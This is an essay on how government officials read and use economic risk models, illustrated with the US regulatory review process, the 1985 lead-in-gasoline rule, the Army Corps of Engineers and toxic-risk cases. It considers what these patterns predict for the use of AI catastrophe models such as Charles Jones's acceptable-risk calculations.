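# How officials read and use the outputs of economic risk models, and what this predicts for models of AI catastrophe

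## What an economic risk model gives an official, and where the number goes

An economic risk model expresses the chance and size of a harm in terms of money, welfare or lost output, so that a government can compare the harm with the cost of preventing it. Governments use such models for floods, air pollution, pandemics and financial crises. One well-known figure from these models is the social cost of carbon, the estimated monetary damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. In the past few years, economists have built similar models for advanced artificial intelligence, where the harm may be mass death, human extinction or economic collapse.

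Scholars of government disagree about what officials do with the output of an economic risk model, which is a separate question from whether the model is right. Some think numbers improve decisions. Others think they serve mainly as a defense against critics. Still others worry that a single figure hides the uncertainty behind it, or think a number gets its authority from the office that issued it. Judging between these views requires knowing what a model produces and who in government reads it.

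### What comes out of the model

The most common output is the expected loss. The analyst lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the probability of each by the loss it would cause, and adds up the results. A 1 percent chance of losing $10 billion therefore has an expected loss of $100 million, the same as a certain loss of $100 million. The full list of outcomes with their probabilities is called a distribution, and analysts usually summarize it as a mean, a median, a worst case or a range.

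Which of these summaries an official uses can determine the policy. Suppose a ministry owns an old dam. Its engineers estimate a 90 percent chance that nothing goes wrong in the next ten years, a 9 percent chance of a spillway failure that floods farmland and costs $500 million, and a 1 percent chance of a collapse above a town that costs $10 billion. The ministry can leave the dam alone. It can spend $30 million on inspections, which would prevent the spillway failure and give enough warning to halve the loss from a collapse. Or it can rebuild the dam for $300 million and remove both dangers.

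| Cost of the measure plus the remaining loss, in $ million | Leave alone | Inspect | Rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0 | 30 | 300 |
| Mean (expected) | 145 | 80 | 300 |
| Worst case | 10,000 | 5,030 | 300 |

An official who goes by the median leaves the dam alone, because in the median outcome nothing happens and money spent on any measure is wasted. One who goes by the mean chooses inspections, which have the lowest average cost. One who wants to limit the worst case rebuilds the dam. All three have done the arithmetic correctly. Governments with many programs usually use the mean, since good and bad luck tend to cancel out across programs, but that reasoning weakens when one loss is too large for the rest of the budget to offset.

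A briefing that gave only the $145 million figure would leave out that $100 million of it comes from an event with a probability of one in a hundred, and that this probability is the input the engineers know least about. If their estimates run from 0.2 to 6 percent, the expected loss from leaving the dam alone ranges from $65 million to $645 million, and above 5.4 percent rebuilding becomes cheaper on average than inspecting. (Looking for such a threshold when nobody can estimate the harm itself is called break-even analysis.) The dollar range is also easy to misread, because it describes how unsure the engineers are about the average loss, and the $10 billion that a collapse would cost lies far outside it.

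Under American guidance, agencies should report expected values and distributions where the information exists, and should analyze uncertainty quantitatively when a rule's likely effects exceed $1 billion. Dudley, Belzer and colleagues (2017), in *Consumer’s Guide to Regulatory Impact Analysis*, describe a common method, Monte Carlo simulation, in which the analyst gives each important input a probability distribution, has a computer repeatedly draw random values, and reports the spread of the results. They regard the expected value as the most important summary for a government that wants to be risk-neutral, but a risk-averse government also needs the rest of the distribution.

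A model of AI catastrophe may give an official a threshold or a budget instead of an expected loss, and the Stanford economist Charles Jones has produced both. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2025) used what he called a toy model in which AI raises economic growth from 2 to 10 percent a year but carries a one-time chance of killing everyone. He solved for the largest chance worth taking, which is the δ at which (1 − δ) times the value of living with fast growth equals the value of living with slow growth, if death counts as zero. The answer depends heavily on how fast extra income loses its value as people grow richer, which economists express as a coefficient of risk aversion. The acceptable risk is about 33 percent with a coefficient of 1, 2 percent with 2, and half a percent with 3, though the last figure would rise to 25 percent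 if AI also halved death rates. He expressed the budget as a share of national income. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so escaping a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's output per head. From such figures he concluded that $100 billion a year for AI safety, about 0.3 percent of GDP, would be easy to justify, against current spending of perhaps $1 billion. Neither output is a forecast. The 2 percent is the most risk that people with certain preferences would accept, and an official who reads it as Jones's estimate of the chance of extinction has misread it. An estimate of the actual chance has to come from another source.

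### From a draft rule to the courts

In the United States, the most clearly defined route for an economic estimate to reach officials is through regulation. President Ford ordered agencies to write economic analyses of their major rules in November 1974. The Mercatus Center's *A Primer on Regulatory Impact Analysis* explains that these were called "inflation impact statements" because many observers wondered whether regulation was adding to the high inflation of the time. President Reagan's Executive Order 12291 of 1981, whose text is held by the Reagan Library, was much stricter. It forbade agencies to regulate unless the potential benefits to society "outweigh" the potential costs. President Clinton replaced it with *Executive Order 12866* (1993), which is still in force. Under this order, benefits need only "justify" costs, and agencies must also weigh effects that are "difficult to quantify,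 but nevertheless essential to consider". "Outweigh" suggests that net benefits must be positive, whereas an agency can argue that benefits "justify" costs even when the net benefits it can express in dollars are negative.

An agency must write a regulatory impact analysis for any rule with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, setting out the expected costs and benefits of the rule and its alternatives. The guidance for these analyses is Circular A-4, from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' budgets and rules. It covers the baseline against which agencies measure effects, how to quantify effects and then monetize them (give them a value in money), and how to test uncertain assumptions. OMB issued the circular in 2003 and revised it heavily in 2023. The 2003 version was reinstated on February 12, 2025, according to the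 White House list of memoranda.

For long-run risks, the most important difference between the two versions is the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which analysts reduce the value of future effects. The 2003 text recommends 3 and 7 percent, and the 2023 revision recommended 2 percent. A loss of $1 billion fifty years from now counts today as about $372 million at 2 percent, $228 million at 3 percent and $34 million at 7 percent. Shrader and Mechanick (2026) point out in *Engaging Economics Researchers to Improve Regulatory Analysis* that a lower rate favors policies that cost a lot now and prevent long-lasting harms. The same model can therefore support a policy under one version and count against it under the other.

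The agency drafts the rule and its analysis together, and its own offices clear them. This internal review can be slow. A memorandum Clinton signed the same day as the order mentions an agency that needed an 18-foot flow chart to describe its process. The draft then goes to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a small office within OMB. OIRA has up to 90 days, with possible extensions, to examine the draft and circulate it to other agencies, and it can return a rule with a written explanation. Only the President, or the Vice President at the President's request, can settle a dispute that OIRA cannot. The agency then publishes the proposal for comment, usually for at least 30 days, although the order recommends 60. It revises the rule and the analysis, OIRA reviews both again, and the agency issues the final rule.

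Opponents may then sue. The 1993 order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a judge will not strike down a rule merely because its estimated costs exceed its estimated benefits. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, however, judges ask whether an agency's decision was "arbitrary and capricious", and the analysis and the public comments are part of the evidence. Dudley and colleagues describe agencies preparing analyses of hundreds or even thousands of pages with litigation in mind.

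Few people read the whole analysis. Agency economists write it, and OMB's analysts check it against Circular A-4. In a memo on the 2003 guidelines, OMB warned agencies that it may return a rule over its analysis. Analysts in other departments are likely to focus on the parts that affect their own work. Companies, campaigners and academics comment on it, but agencies often hire contractors to sort the comments, and Shrader and Mechanick advise economists to write for a reader who has five minutes. Senior officials see even less of the full text. The 1993 order requires each agency head to personally approve an annual regulatory plan, which summarizes each important rule and, where possible, gives preliminary estimates of its costs and benefits. According to the Mercatus Center, policymakers and journalists often focus most on the cost-benefit part of an analysis, ahead of the account of the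 problem and the alternatives. Dudley and colleagues wrote their guide for policymakers without technical training because dense writing can hide an analysis's assumptions and uncertainties.

This system rests largely on presidential orders, so a president could dismantle much of it by signing another. President Trump extended OIRA's review to agencies that earlier presidents had exempted, but the Department of Energy proposed to rescind 16 energy efficiency standards without any cost-benefit analysis, as Shrader and Mechanick note. The general requirement still had enough force in November 2026 that Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center argued for exempting tax and transfer rules from it, in an essay that Speck (2026) excerpted in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*.

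Britain's nearest counterpart to Circular A-4 is the Green Book, the Treasury's guidance to departments on appraising policies and projects. Other developed countries also require impact assessments, though these often contain fewer numbers than American ones.

### Bills and briefing notes

When a full committee of Congress approves a bill, the nonpartisan Congressional Budget Office (CBO) normally publishes a budget score, an estimate of how the bill would change federal spending, revenue and deficits. The main readers are members of Congress and their staff. A score is narrower than a cost-benefit analysis. A bill to rebuild the imaginary dam would score as roughly $300 million of spending, and the score would include the farmland and lives saved only through their effect on the government's finances.

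The remaining route, from an outside report to a briefing note, has no fixed procedure. A university or think tank publishes an estimate, and an adviser who has read it, or read the press coverage, puts a sentence about it into a note of a few pages for a minister or legislator. Each person along the way has a reason to shorten the material, so a distribution may become a range and then a single figure, and the assumptions may move to an annex or disappear. Jones's estimates reached the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco more directly, when he spoke as a guest in a seminar series the Bank runs to learn about new technology, but no rule required the Bank to consider his figures in a decision. An agency that relied on the same figures in a major regulation would have to defend them to OIRA, to commenters and possibly to a judge.

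### What counts as using a number

An official can receive a figure, and even quote it, without it making a difference. The American sociologist Carol Weiss, who studied how research enters government, distinguished several meanings of "use" in the 1970s, and later writers commonly work with three. In instrumental use, officials base a decision on a finding, as when the ministry compares $80 million with $145 million and orders inspections. In conceptual use, a finding changes how people think, perhaps without any immediate decision. Officials who had regarded the dam as a maintenance problem might come to see it as a small chance of a disaster, and years later write a different safety law. In symbolic use, people cite a number to support a choice somebody has already made, as when a minister who promised the town a new dam cites the $10 billion and leaves out the 1 percent.

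It is hard to tell from the outside whether an analysis shaped a rule or was written to fit it, partly because an agency develops both at the same time and the published document looks much the same either way. Dudley and colleagues repeat an earlier judgment that some analyses look like defenses of a choice the agency had already made rather than aids to making it. The 1993 order gives researchers some evidence, because it requires an agency to identify, after publication, the substantive changes it made since submitting the draft to OIRA and which of them OIRA suggested. But this record starts only at submission, when the agency has usually already chosen the option it wants.

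## The view that numbers improve decisions

Defenders of cost-benefit analysis accept that agencies sometimes write an analysis to justify a choice they have already made, but they think officials would choose worse without one. In the best-known statement of this view, *Is There a Role for Benefit-Cost Analysis in Environmental, Health, and Safety Regulation?*, the economists Arrow, Cropper and colleagues (1996) called it "almost irresponsible" not to conduct such analyses, and wanted agencies to do so for every major regulatory decision. They wanted the analysis to inform officials' decisions rather than determine them, so an agency could choose an option whose expected benefits fell well short of its costs if it explained why.

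### Alarm, pressure and a common unit

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who later ran OIRA under President Obama, defends cost-benefit analysis in *Cognition and Cost-Benefit Analysis* as a way to correct predictable errors of judgment. He finds this defense more plausible than economists' usual one, that the analysis prevents waste. People judge a danger partly by how easily they can recall an example, so a recent accident may lead to a strict rule while a larger but less memorable hazard goes unregulated. Alarm then spreads because people take others' worry as evidence and hesitate to contradict it in public. They may also see a measure's benefits clearly and overlook its costs.

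An official cannot avoid these errors by always being cautious. Sunstein (2006) points out in *The Availability Heuristic, Intuitive Cost-Benefit Analysis, and Climate Change* that a precaution against one risk may increase another. For example, Arthur Fraas, who spent a decade reviewing environmental rules at OMB, writes in *The Role of Economic Analysis in Shaping Environmental Policy* (1991) that stricter fuel-economy standards would probably make cars less safe.

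Lobbying distorts judgment too. Dudley and Ellig (2024), in *Regulatory Reform*, summarize an economic theory that regulators make compromises reflecting each party's political strength, and that small groups with much at stake spend heavily to influence the regulators. An estimate of everyone's gains and losses at least includes those of people without a lobbyist.

Putting effects in a common unit also lets officials compare rules that they would otherwise consider one at a time. Arrow and colleagues compared rules by the cost per statistical life saved, which is a rule's cost divided by the number of deaths it should prevent. A 1979 drinking water standard cost about $200,000 per life. A 1990 hazardous waste rule for wood-preserving chemicals cost more than $6.3 trillion per life. A figure that high implies that the rule would prevent only a tiny fraction of one death. Moving money from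 rules like the hazardous waste rule to rules like the drinking water standard would save more lives for the same spending.

The same comparison can improve a single rule. In 1984 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) drafted a plan to phase out asbestos in all products. When its analysts looked at each product separately, they found that the cost of avoiding one cancer varied enormously. Fraas reports later estimates of about $100,000 for replacement drum brake linings, $120 million for asbestos shingles and more than $6 billion for asbestos diaphragms. EPA's final rule of 1989 exempted diaphragms and nine other categories of product. EPA estimated that the rule would achieve 95 percent of the reduction in cancers from a total ban, at a tenth of the cost. The rule still covered shingles, so the agency had only partly followed the comparison.

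Sunstein's argument supports counting deaths and costs more directly than it supports putting a monetary value on deaths. An official who learns that a dreaded hazard kills four people a year no longer overestimates the danger, even if nobody has put a value on a life. Monetary values become useful when a measure has different kinds of effects, such as fewer sick children, longer-lasting engines and more expensive fuel, and someone has to decide whether the measure is worthwhile overall.

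Defenders also value publication, because outsiders can dispute a written estimate more easily than an official's impression. Arrow and colleagues wanted outside experts to review the largest analyses, and one agency to set standard values so that nobody could pick a convenient discount rate for each rule. Some of these ideas have lasted. *Identifying the analytical implications of alternative regulatory philosophies* (Fraas and Morgenstern, 2014) compared OIRA's reports to Congress from 1997 to 2012 and found that the Clinton, Bush and Obama administrations all treated cost-benefit analysis as a shared framework, differing modestly over matters such as hard-to-measure benefits. Fraas and Morgenstern had both worked inside the regulatory system, and the reports show what administrations professed, which may differ from how they decided.

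### Lead in gasoline

Defenders of this view often cite the 1985 US rule that removed most of the lead from gasoline. Refiners had added lead since the 1920s to raise octane cheaply. The EPA first regulated it in 1973, mainly because lead ruins the catalytic converters that clean a car's exhaust. Before 1981, the agency estimated the costs of its major rules but not their benefits.

In 1981 the new Reagan administration reconsidered the limits on lead in gasoline, after refiners complained of costs as high as $1 billion a year. All sides expected weaker rules, according to Loeb's *Leading the Charge*, but in October 1982 EPA tightened them to 1.1 grams of lead per gallon of leaded gasoline. Fraas credits the agency's analysts, who found during the review that lead in city dwellers' blood had fallen along with lead in gasoline. Loeb points to the refiners, many of whom had come to oppose deregulation.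 Even on Fraas's account, the persuasive finding was medical and did not need to be converted into dollars.

The dollar estimates mattered more in the next round. In March 1984 EPA's policy office published an analysis in which the benefits of a much lower limit far exceeded the costs. In August the agency proposed a limit of 0.10 grams from January 1986. It published the final analysis, *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985), the following February.

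To estimate the cost, these economists ran a computer model of American refineries under the old limit and again under the new one. The difference in cost for 1986 was $608 million. They also estimated that the rule would keep 172,000 children's blood lead below the level at which federal health officials advised further tests. Without the rule, those children would need an average of about $900 of medical care and $2,600 of extra schooling each, or about $600 million in total. Drivers would save $914 million on spark plugs, exhaust systems and oil changes, and $187 million on fuel. Fewer drivers would put cheap leaded gasoline into cars built for unleaded, and the economists valued the cleaner exhaust at $222 million. These benefits came to about $1.9 billion, three times the cost.

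EPA did not rely on a much larger potential benefit. New studies linked lead to high blood pressure in men, and if the link was real, the rule would prevent about 5,000 deaths in 1986 and add $5.9 billion to the benefits. Other scientists had had little time to examine the studies, so EPA published totals with and without this effect.

| Limit in 1986 (grams per leaded gallon) | Refining cost, $ million | Net benefit without blood pressure, $ million | Net benefit with blood pressure, $ million |
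|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 178 | 455 | 3,783 |
| 0.40 | 269 | 738 | 4,770 |
| 0.30 | 364 | 946 | 5,643 |
| 0.20 | 467 | 1,131 | 6,451 |
| 0.10 | 608 | 1,316 | 7,213 |

The table uses the economists' middle assumption, in which misfueling continues unchanged at 0.50 grams and falls by 80 percent at 0.10. The last step, from 0.20 to 0.10, would cost another $141 million and bring $326 million in extra benefits, even without counting those related to blood pressure.

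EPA chose a limit of 0.10. It had already proposed that limit, so the final analysis only confirmed it, and the analysis's influence is easier to see in the timetable. The agency had also considered a gradual schedule that would reach 0.10 only in 1988. Instead, it kept the 1986 date and added an earlier cut, to 0.50 in July 1985. Leaving out blood-pressure benefits, Schwartz and colleagues estimated net benefits over three years at $2.5 billion for the final schedule and $2.0 billion for the gradual one. Albert Nichols, who headed EPA's economic analysis division, wrote in EPA Journal's *Phasing Down Lead in Gasoline* (1985) that the estimated health gains "helped speed up the regulatory process", although many other factors were important. Nichols was an author of the analysis and had reason to think well of it, but his claim is fairly modest.

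EPA stopped at 0.10 grams per gallon instead of banning lead because some older engines seemed to need a little lead to protect their valves. According to GAO's *Air Pollution* (1986), a summary from Congress's audit office, EPA concluded that these engines needed 0.04 to 0.07 grams per gallon. The economists had ranked the limits EPA was considering, but their estimates do not explain the choice to stop at 0.10 because they put no money value on engine durability.

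Publishing a draft improved the figures. Comments and new information raised the estimated benefit to children from $271 million in the draft to $602 million in the final version, and cut the estimated fuel saving from $360 million to $190 million. Assuming misfueling would end, the net benefit excluding blood pressure benefits rose only from $1.2 billion to $1.4 billion, because these changes partly offset each other.

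EPA later used the lead case to answer environmentalists who feared that economic analysis would weaken rules. It reviewed 15 of its own analyses and estimated that they cost about $10 million to prepare, while the improvements recommended in three of them were worth more than $10 billion, including $6.7 billion from lead. The agency called this a return of 1,000 to 1. However, it took the benefit figures from the same analyses it was judging, and the lead figure matches a 1985 estimate that assumed the rule would end misfueling completely. Under the economists' more realistic assumption, the estimate was $5.9 billion.

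### When a range can rank options

Defenders of numerical estimates argue that officials need to know which option is better, and that a very uncertain estimate can be enough for that. They are responding to critics who object that a figure such as $1,316 million implies a precision that nobody has. In the lead analysis, the net benefit in 1986 ranged from $980 million to $7.3 billion for the 0.10 limit and from $455 million to $5.2 billion for the 0.50 limit, depending on misfueling and on whether the analysis counted effects on blood pressure. Although these ranges overlap heavily, the 0.10 limit had the higher net benefit under every combination of assumptions, by at least $259 million, because the uncertain inputs raised or lowered both totals together.

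Defenders also say that an official who refuses to give a number still has to guess. A National Academies committee on health and safety regulation observed that any regulatory decision commits somebody's resources. A ministry that declines to rebuild a dam is assuming the dam is safe enough, and nobody can correct that assumption if the ministry publishes no estimate.

The first reply is sound, but we know a ranking holds only under the assumptions that someone has tested. Schwartz and colleagues called their conclusion "very robust" after varying their assumptions about misfueling and blood pressure. Fraas later questioned the maintenance savings, because drivers who stood to save so much should have switched to unleaded gasoline in the 1970s. If we remove those savings from the published tables, and leave out blood pressure as EPA did, the ranking depends on how much misfueling continues.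 If the rule ends misfueling, the 0.50 limit beats 0.10, by $620 million to $463 million. Under the middle assumption, 0.10 still ranks first, but by only $13 million over 0.20.

EPA probably made the right choice anyway. Its economists had left out lasting damage to children's brains, and counting the blood pressure benefits alone would restore the original order. But this defense of the rule depends on effects that the agency had not priced or had chosen not to rely on.

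A range is too wide to rank two options when some plausible values of an input favor one option and some favor the other. In the imaginary dam example, inspections do better on average than doing nothing across the engineers' whole range, so their uncertainty doesn't affect that choice. It does affect the choice between inspecting and rebuilding, because the better option changes at 5.4 percent. EPA faced the same problem when it tightened the standard for lead in outdoor air in 2008. Resources for the Future, a Washington research institute, found a net benefit under some assumptions and a net loss under others, depending partly on the discount rate for children's future earnings, and saw no definitive case either way. Fraas had found that wide ranges often made EPA's analyses hard to use, and Arrow and colleagues conceded that there is sometimes "too much uncertainty" to say whether benefits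 exceed costs.

The argument about hidden guesses is also slightly overstated. A ministry that inspects the dam, and cares only about average cost, has implied that the chance of collapse is below 5.4 percent, but not that it is a specific figure such as 1 percent. If the evidence cannot narrow the range, publishing the 5.4 percent threshold fully discloses the ministry's guess, and a single best estimate adds an opinion that the decision did not require.

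### What officials should do with a new model

If this view is right, officials who receive a new risk model will use it to compare several options, and they will change their choice when the ranking changes, whether that makes policy stricter or weaker. They will correct the figures when critics find mistakes, even if the correction hurts their case. A wide range of estimates should not stop them from choosing if one option ranks first across the whole range. If the ranking changes within the range, they are likely to look for better evidence on the input that causes the change. A change in the party in power should make only a modest difference to this behavior.

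Catastrophes are a harder test of this view. In *The real world of cost-benefit analysis*, Sunstein (2013) notes that agencies seldom face catastrophic scenarios or "fat tails" (distributions in which extreme losses are unusually likely), and that they tend to use standardized methods when they do. Officials will therefore probably run a new catastrophe model with the usual discount rates and the usual value for a death avoided. Those conventions do not give the probability of an event that has never happened, so on this view officials should turn to break-even analysis.

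The view that numbers improve decisions would be much less convincing if officials cited models only after making up their minds. Studies of draft and final rules can help to detect this. The same is true if officials gave a vague estimate as much weight as a precise one, which researchers have tested in experiments.

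## The view that numbers defend decisions and stand in for trust

An official who has already made a decision may still want a number, because other people have to accept the decision and may not trust the official's judgment. The historian Theodore Porter built a theory on this need in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) and restated it briefly in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996). Porter argues that experts can settle questions by informal judgment when they know and trust one another, but have to show that they followed rules when they answer to suspicious strangers. Strict calculation is one way to show this.

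In Porter's view, heavy use of numbers is therefore a sign of weakness. In the 1920s and 1930s, leading American accountants argued that a company's figures are often misleading on their own, and that the public should rely on accountants to interpret them. Regulators wanted standard categories instead. The profession had to set up its own standards board to stop the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from dictating everything, and accountants lost much of their freedom to interpret the figures.

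Porter sees some value in such rules. They can prevent favoritism, as Porter and Florin discuss in the interview *The Greatest Number*. For example, officials who awarded welfare payments by their own sense of need might favor people close to them. But experts often follow fixed rules reluctantly, and would make more exceptions if outsiders trusted them.

### Dams, railroads and rival agencies

Porter's main case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds the federal government's levees, harbors and many of its dams. Early American estimates of the value of public works were loose. *The origin of cost–benefit analysis* (Jiang and Marggraf, 2021) reproduces a government report of 1826 that estimated a canal's benefits at $81.6 million and its costs at $22.4 million. The benefits included $36.8 million for higher land values and $39.0 million for more valuable produce, but these overlap,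 since land near a canal becomes more valuable partly because its produce does.

Early in the twentieth century, people usually accepted the Corps's figures on its authority, according to *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a chapter of Porter's book. The members of Congress who oversaw the Corps wanted projects for their own districts and asked few hard questions. The Flood Control Act of 1936 required that a project's benefits, "to whomsoever they may accrue", exceed its estimated costs. The act and similar laws also greatly increased spending on water projects, which created more opponents.

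Electricity companies objected to competition from public dams. They argued that the Corps overstated the value of hydroelectric power by ignoring how demand varies through the day. Railroads made similar complaints about waterways. Both sent representatives to congressional hearings to question the Corps about its sampling, freight forecasts and interest rates. They stopped few projects, but the Corps could no longer defend its estimates by appealing to its own judgment.

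Other agencies caused more trouble. The Corps controlled floods and the Bureau of Reclamation irrigated dry land, and both wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. A presidential directive gave the project to whichever agency's purpose would bring the larger benefits. But the agencies measured benefits differently and got conflicting results. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the fight lasted more than a decade.

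Officials concluded that they needed common methods. In 1950 an interagency committee published a guide known as the Green Book (not to be confused with the British Green Book). In 1952 the Bureau of the Budget, OMB's predecessor, issued stricter rules for reviewing water projects. Agencies increasingly hired economists to apply the methods and give them a theoretical basis.

Porter's explanation fits the timing better than larger budgets do, because the agencies standardized their methods after the disputes of the 1940s rather than when the 1936 act took effect. It also fits the contrast with France. In 1844 the French engineer Jules Dupuit worked out how to value a bridge or canal by what its users would have paid above the price, which is still the theoretical basis of cost-benefit analysis. Yet the Corps des Ponts et Chaussées, the state's road and bridge engineers, never adopted such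 calculations as a common rule. Jiang and Marggraf attribute this partly to the corps's secure legal monopoly, which meant it had no rival agency to reach agreement with. Its members proposed competing methods in their own journal, and French officials also considered security and reliability without quantifying them.

The French engineers knew how to calculate benefits long before the Americans did, so a difference in knowledge cannot explain why only the Americans adopted strict rules. But two countries are not much evidence for a general theory, and these two differed in other ways. For example, the French engineers worked mainly on transport, while the Americans worked mainly on water projects.

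Trusting officials has drawbacks too. *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of Porter's book in Issues in Science and Technology, describes British regulation as closed, informal and paternalistic. It attributes the "mad cow" epidemic largely to a complacent government, which had not even created a database of affected cattle.

### Policy choices presented as science

Legal scholars have described similar behavior in agencies that expect to defend their rules in court. Wagner (1995), in *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation*, argued that American agencies exaggerate how much science contributes to limits on toxic substances, to avoid answering for policy choices. Scientists can count nasal tumors in mice that receive high doses of formaldehyde, but they cannot measure what low doses do to people, so someone has to choose how to extrapolate from one to the other. When experts tried two options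 for each of three such choices about the chemical perchloroethylene, the highest risk estimate was 35,000 times the lowest.

Wagner thinks some agencies hide these choices unintentionally, because officials hand the whole problem to scientists, who fill the gaps with their own values. EPA's 1979 limit on ozone in outdoor air looks more deliberate. EPA had proposed a limit of 0.10 parts per million, and conceded that any choice between zero and 0.15 was "necessarily subjective". Less than seven months later it chose 0.12. The head of EPA had met repeatedly with White House officials, and had reportedly postponed a press conference to review more economic data. The final rule contained fifteen pages of scientific justification and four sentences on economic effects. EPA had a legal reason to say so little about economics, because it read the Clean Air Act as forbidding it to consider cost.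 A federal court upheld the limit.

Wagner also describes officials who chose a policy first and then looked for science to support it. In 1982 EPA declined to regulate formaldehyde and presented the decision as almost entirely scientific. It did not disclose that its explanation departed from the prevailing evidence and from its usual assumptions. Wagner's cases are not a random sample, and the clearest ones come from the early Reagan years. But some industry lawyers took the argument seriously. *The Reverse Science Charade* (Conrad 2003) called Wagner's article one of the decade's most significant on environmental regulation, and Conrad worked for the American Chemistry Council, an industry group.

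Agencies can also do economic analysis after they have made a decision. In work that Wagner cites, the law professor Thomas McGarity found that staff teams at EPA often made important policy choices before senior appointees did, and could disguise them behind a "veneer of professional consensus". Williams (2012) wrote in a letter to a House committee that agencies often decide early and then press their economists to support the decision. If so, even good estimates cannot have caused the decision.

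### Writing for judges and the White House

Fear of losing in court encourages agencies to produce numbers they do not believe. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled against the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) over its workplace limit on benzene, a carcinogen. OSHA had admitted that nobody could quantify the cancer risk precisely, but the Court's main opinion required evidence that exposure to 10 parts per million more likely than not posed a significant risk. Agencies afterwards felt compelled to supply numerical risk estimates, although McGarity pointed out that these could vary a millionfold depending on the model.

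Judges who demand a technical explanation from an agency often accept the agency's word that the explanation is correct. An agency that presents a judgment as a calculation will therefore probably win, but it risks losing if it admits that it made a judgment. Wagner concluded that the courts thereby make this charade "almost obligatory".

Courts have sometimes demanded economic figures too. Chen (2017), in *Essays on the Cost-Benefit Administrative State*, describes two cases that the SEC lost. In 2005 a court faulted it for not quantifying the cost of making mutual funds appoint independent chairs. In 2011 the same court struck down a rule on shareholders' nominees for company boards, partly because the SEC had too little data on the benefits. When Ellig (2019) interviewed 25 senior agency officials, 15 of them economists, many believed that the quality of an economic analysis affects the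 risk of losing in court, though a minority thought it made little difference. Carrigan, Ellig and Xie note in *Regulatory Impact Analysis and Litigation Risk* that a prominent analysis may also give judges more to criticize.

A court that wants an agency to justify a rule with numbers may still accept poor ones. Chen argues that judges applying the "arbitrary and capricious" test can ask an agency only for a "rationalizing" analysis, which shows that the rule makes sense under some acceptable set of numbers. Suppose the ministry with the old dam had already promised to rebuild it. At a 6 percent chance of collapse, the top of its engineers' range, rebuilding costs $300 million on average and inspecting costs $330 million. The ministry can defend its promise with a figure its own engineers consider possible, even though inspecting is far cheaper at their best estimate.

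White House review creates a different problem in Chen's mathematical model. An agency knows more than the White House about a rule's effects and reports on them. OIRA, the White House's review office, can check the report, but checking takes resources. The further apart the agency's and the White House's policy preferences are, the less informative the report becomes. If the agency is known to want strict rules, for instance, the White House has reason to doubt a precise claim that strictness is necessary. Critics can also make reports vaguer. Even an agency that agrees completely with the White House will make its report less precise if someone with much more extreme views is reading it and can influence the final rule. These results follow from the model's assumptions, and Chen did not test them on real analyses.

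### When a defensive number becomes a constraint

The main objection to Porter's view is that a number can limit an official who adopted it only for protection. After 1936, the Corps could not get a flood-control project authorized unless it found that the benefits exceeded the costs. Porter acknowledges that shared methods reduced the agencies' autonomy somewhat. EPA's 1982 decision to tighten the limits on lead in gasoline may be another example. According to an account Wagner cites, Anne Gorsuch, then the head of EPA, had decided to rescind the limits before seeing any analysis. Analysis was at most one of the reasons the agency tightened them instead.

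Porter's defenders can reply that a method constrains an agency only when somebody enforces it. The Bureau of Reclamation counted large indirect benefits from irrigation and refused to accept the 1950 guide's limits on them. Porter compares such rules to the tax code, in which accountants keep finding loopholes and the authorities keep writing rules to close them. Agencies can also keep a method and change its assumptions. Wagner cites the political scientist Mark Rushefsky, who found that federal guidelines for estimating cancer risks between 1976 and 1984 looked purely scientific but changed predictably with the administration. A government may also abandon a figure, as the Trump administration did with the social cost of carbon in 2025.

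The objection is strongest where an outside body controls both the method and the approval, as the Bureau of the Budget tried to do for water projects. A number that an agency adopted to defend its decisions can then change later ones. An agency that chooses its own inputs and reviews its own work can much more easily reach the answer it wants.

### When people distrust the number

If officials use numbers because people distrust officials, people may come to distrust the numbers too. *Funny Numbers* (Porter, 2012) describes how this happened to American mental hospitals. In the early nineteenth century, a Massachusetts asylum reported curing more than 90 percent of patients whose illness was recent. Cure rates helped asylums raise money, so other doctors had reason to question them. In 1877 Pliny Earle, who ran another asylum in the state, found that the rate had been calculated only among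 discharged patients, which left out everyone who had died there. Asylums also rarely corrected for relapses. One of Earle's own patients had entered 59 times and left "recovered" 46 times.

Cost-benefit analysis can provoke the same kind of argument. In the Chehalis Basin in Washington state, cost-benefit analyses of flood control failed to end a long political dispute and even contributed to it, according to a study published by the Cato Institute. By contrast, the Congressional Budget Office's estimates get much of their authority from the office itself.

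An experiment by Chen gives some reason to doubt that the source matters this much. Chen showed 1,004 online participants a policy from Congress, a federal trucking regulator or an invented association of trucking companies, with or without a quantified cost-benefit argument. Chen found no evidence that the argument's effect depended on who made it, though the argument may have slightly increased support overall. However, the participants were ordinary people with no stake in the decision, and nobody told them why the trucking companies' figures might be biased, as somebody usually would tell officials.

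### Who would want a new risk model

If Porter and Wagner are right, officials will be more likely to commission or cite a new risk model when a decision comes under attack, such as after opponents sue, a rival agency publishes its own estimate, or the White House questions a draft. A new regulator with powerful rivals will also use such models more than an established body whose judgment people accept. An agency that is legally forbidden to consider costs will probably leave monetary estimates out of its public reasons, even if its officials have read them.

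On this view, the use of AI catastrophe models will depend less on their methods than on which officials need to defend a decision. Charles Jones's calculations for AI show how easily this could happen, because the acceptable chance of extinction depends heavily on the assumed risk aversion. An official criticized for allowing a dangerous system could cite the 33 percent figure, and one criticized for delaying it could cite the half a percent. Neither would need to dispute Jones's algebra. Officials could treat uncertainty just as flexibly. Reagan's officials demanded "hard proof" of harm when they wanted to weaken a rule, whereas OSHA after 1980 produced precise estimates to protect its rules in court.

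Porter's theory is worse at explaining why an official would commission a model when nobody is complaining and then give up a popular policy because of the result.

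## The view that a single figure hides doubt and crowds out the rest

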